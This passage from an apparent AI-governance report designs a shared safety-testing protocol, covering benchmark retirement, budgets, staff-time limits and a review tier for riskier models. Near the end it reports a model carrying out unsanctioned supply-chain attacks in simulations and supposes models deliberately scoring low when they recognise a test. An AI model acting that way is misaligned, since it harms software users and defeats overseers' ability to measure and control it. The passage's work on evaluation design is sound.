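Accepting any published result would save more, but results for the same benchmark can come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems and Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489, while later Anthropic models did all 500. At worst, leaving out 23 problems could shift a score by almost five points. The actual effect is probably much smaller, since Epoch AI found that leaving out its own 16 excluded problems would change one model's score by only 0.1 points. Insisting on identical tests would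 therefore exclude some usable results. The organisers can accept a result from a slightly different version if even the worst-case shift would not change the decision.

Reuse across borders is harder. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that regulators differ in what they emphasise and what evidence they expect, and that test methods are not standardised enough for others to verify the results. In other industries, countries have agreements to accept one another's accredited laboratories and certificates. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national policies, counts membership of these agreements as one measure of readiness for cross-border cooperation on AI. Singapore announced an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms in October, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). Accreditation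 can show that a laboratory is competent, but results from two competent laboratories would still not be comparable if they used different hacking tests.

### Replacing and retiring tests

Every core test has a one-year term, which the organisers can renew once. After that, it has to compete with new proposals to stay in the core.

With a fixed term for each test, the people who want to keep a test have to make the case for it. The alternative is to keep each test until someone shows that it no longer works. This would preserve long records of progress, and some good tests remain useful for years. But the people best placed to retire a test often have reasons to keep it. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, argue that developers have little incentive to give up a benchmark that makes their models look good, and that its creators may want to protect their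 work and reputation.

San Joaquin and colleagues list seven reasons for retiring a benchmark, including scores near the maximum, leaked answers, a high rate of errors and tasks that no longer matter. They suggest that organisers plan for a benchmark's retirement when they create it, publish a report with instructions for reading old results, and provide an appeals process. They also allow partial retirement, in which the organisers fix or remove some tasks and keep the rest.

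OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores 18 months after the test's release and advised other developers to do the same. Besides the faulty checks, OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original solution or exact problem details for some tasks, so the models had seen those tasks in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The company recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, although it had found some leaked answers there too. Epoch AI labels the older test "Flawed" but still publishes results for it.

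A yearly review that looked only at scores would have missed this, because the best score in August 2025 was about 75%, which seemed to leave plenty of room for progress. The review therefore has to examine tasks that strong models keep failing. At least six engineers checked each problem in OpenAI's audit. If each check took an hour at $150, the audit cost about $124,000. Checking a random sample of 30 problems the same way would cost $27,000 and easily reveal that more than half were faulty.

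OpenAI's advice to drop the test was useful, but the company had a stake in the decision because it had created the test and sells models that the test measures. In the shared protocol, the organisers decide whether to drop a test, and both developers and sponsors can appeal. When the organisers replace a test, the central team runs the old and new versions on the same three public models so that readers can relate the old scores to the new ones.

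A sponsor can add a new test while there is room under the ceiling. After that, it must also propose removing tests that use at least as many staff-weeks as the new one. The rule counts staff-weeks because sponsors could get around a limit on the number of tests by combining five small tests into one large one. Under any replacement rule, covering a new danger may mean removing a test that is still useful. Allowing unlimited additions would avoid this but make every other test harder to complete on time.

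### The budget for four major releases

The table adds the shared costs, using the earlier example's $1.13 million a year for building tests and a rate of $150 an hour for the central team.

| Item | Calculation | Money | Developer's staff-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core tests | 4 × $122,000; 4 × 8 weeks | $488,000 | 32 |
| Access, support and reporting | 4 × 4 weeks | – | 16 |
| Reserve for repeats | 4 × $28,000; 4 × 3 weeks | $112,000 | 12 |
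| Screens for minor updates | 8 × $1,000; 8 × 0.5 weeks | $8,000 | 4 |
| Trial of next year's tests | | – | 4 |
| Share of building tests | $1.13 million ÷ 6 | $188,000 | – |
| Share of central team | 10 × $288,000 ÷ 6 | $480,000 | – |
| **Total** | | **$1.28 million** | **68** |
| **Ceiling** | | **$2 million** | **80** |

Each major release needs 17 of the 21 days: three to set up access, eight for testing, four to check and report the results, and two in reserve. Testing takes eight days mainly because the five red-teamers each work 40 hours, which takes a full week.

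The central team is the largest expense after the core tests, and its cost hardly depends on the number of tasks. Halving the number of attempts in the four tests other than the safeguards test would save only $184,000 a year and barely reduce the developer's staff time, since someone would still have to arrange access and explain the model's safeguards.

### Ten sponsors with one modest test each

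Suppose ten sponsors each ask for one more test before every major release. Each test has 40 tasks, with five attempts per task at $25 per attempt, so it costs $5,000 per release. The sponsor pays for building it. Each test also takes half a day of the schedule and one staff-week of the developer's time, slightly less than the average in the earlier example of 50 tests.

| Added tests | Money per year | Staff-weeks per year | Days per release |
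|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.28 million | 68 | 17 |
| 3 | $1.34 million | 80 | 18.5 |
| 4 | $1.36 million | **84** | 19 |
| 8 | $1.44 million | **100** | 21 |
| 9 | $1.46 million | **104** | **21.5** |
| 10 | $1.48 million | **108** | **22** |

The fourth test breaks the limit on staff time, and the ninth breaks the limit on days. All ten fit within the budget, so organisers who counted only computing would approve them all with half a million dollars to spare, and the developer would need 35% more staff time than it had agreed to.

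Each sponsor's request is reasonable. The fourth sponsor could fairly complain that its test is no more burdensome than the three before it and may be more important. The organisers should therefore compare all the proposals once a year rather than fill the remaining places on a first-come basis.

They might also want to use the reserve to add three more tests. The planned work would then total exactly 80 staff-weeks, so the first serious fault in the software would push the protocol over the limit.

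Making all ten tests optional would keep developers within the ceiling only if they felt free to refuse tests. With six developers and public results, everyone can see who declined, and a company that skips a safety test may look as if it has something to hide. The organisers can reduce this pressure by listing only the developers that ran each optional test, although readers could still work out which ones declined.

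### Signs that the protocol is too heavy

The organisers check for four warning signs every six months. CMIP6 had versions of all of them.

| Sign | When to act | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Late submissions | Two developers miss the deadline for the same test | They brought a launch forward |
| Skipped optional tests | Fewer than three developers run one | The test suits few models |
| Unused results | Nobody has used a result in the decision it was meant to inform for a year | No model came close to the threshold |
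| Changing specifications | More than two changes after the freeze lead to repeats | Sponsors corrected serious errors |

Unused results are the hardest to interpret. A test for a dangerous ability that no model has yet may be worth keeping even if its results have never changed a decision. The organisers should ask whether anyone looked at the result before deciding. If the person named in the proposal never opened the report, the organisers can probably drop the test.

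For each release, each developer also reports how many staff-weeks it spent and how many days it lost, with reasons. Developers could exaggerate to get the protocol cut, but a company that reports three times as much work as the other five will have to explain why. Without these figures, the organisers would notice an excessive burden only after developers had started missing deadlines.

### Dangers that a small core could miss

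The best objection to this design is that the organisers chose the five tests partly because every developer could afford them. The worst dangers may be rare, expensive to test or too new for anyone to have written a test. A model that completes 3,000 runs without a failure could still fail once in every thousand uses, and 200 hours of red-teaming is very little compared with the effort a determined attacker could make.

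Recent findings support the objection. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with software that other people will install. A core frozen the previous January might have included a general test for acting without permission but no test for this behaviour. A developer whose model passed all five tests could then call it safe with more confidence than the evidence justified.

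Making the core large enough to cover such dangers would cost every developer more and still miss some of them. The protocol instead has a heavier tier for the models most likely to need it. The idea has a precedent in Hassabis's proposal, in which the standards body would use capability benchmarks to decide which models count as "frontier", as Fortune (2026) reports. Any one of these would trigger a review:

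- The 95% interval around a model's score on a dangerous ability reaches a threshold set in advance.
- The model gains at least ten points over the last fully tested model on the general screen.
- A government institute or vetted tester presents evidence of a serious danger outside the core.
- The organisers draw the release at random, with a chance of one in ten.

Using the interval instead of the score makes the trigger more cautious. If the threshold is 50% and a model solves 42% of the 80 hacking tasks, the upper end of its interval is about 53%, so it gets a review. Some models will be reviewed unnecessarily, but a few weeks of extra work is better than missing a danger that could do lasting harm.

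Training compute would be a simpler trigger, because developers know it before training ends and can't lower it by making a model perform badly. But AISI acknowledged in 2024 that compute was an imperfect guide and could miss other risky systems. Compute could serve as an extra trigger.

Each review has its own limit of $1 million, 40 staff-weeks and 14 days of added delay. The $1 million covers 30,000 varied runs at $10 each, 3,000 hours of red-teaming at $150 an hour, and $250,000 for long tasks and secure test environments.

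| Yearly total | No reviews | One review | Four reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $1.28 million | $2.28 million | $5.28 million |
| Staff-weeks | 68 | 108 | 228 |
| Added delay | None | Up to 14 days | Up to 56 days |

One review a year is well within what a large developer would probably accept. Four reviews would take nearly five full-time employees and cost slightly more than $5 million, which is still near the bottom of the likely range. But the developer would strongly resist eight weeks of delay. If every release triggered a review, the organisers would have to raise the thresholds or admit that the core was too small for current models.

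A smaller developer could find even one review difficult. Exempting it would be a mistake, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small company makes it. The other developers or a government could pay for the review, but money would not replace the specialists needed for it.

The trigger also gives developers a reason to keep scores low, and a model might deliberately do badly if it recognises the test. The random draw makes low scores a less reliable way to avoid a review. A developer with four major releases a year has about a 34% chance of having at least one drawn. If a review finds much greater ability than the core test did, the organisers know the core test is failing and can check whether other models' scores were also too low.
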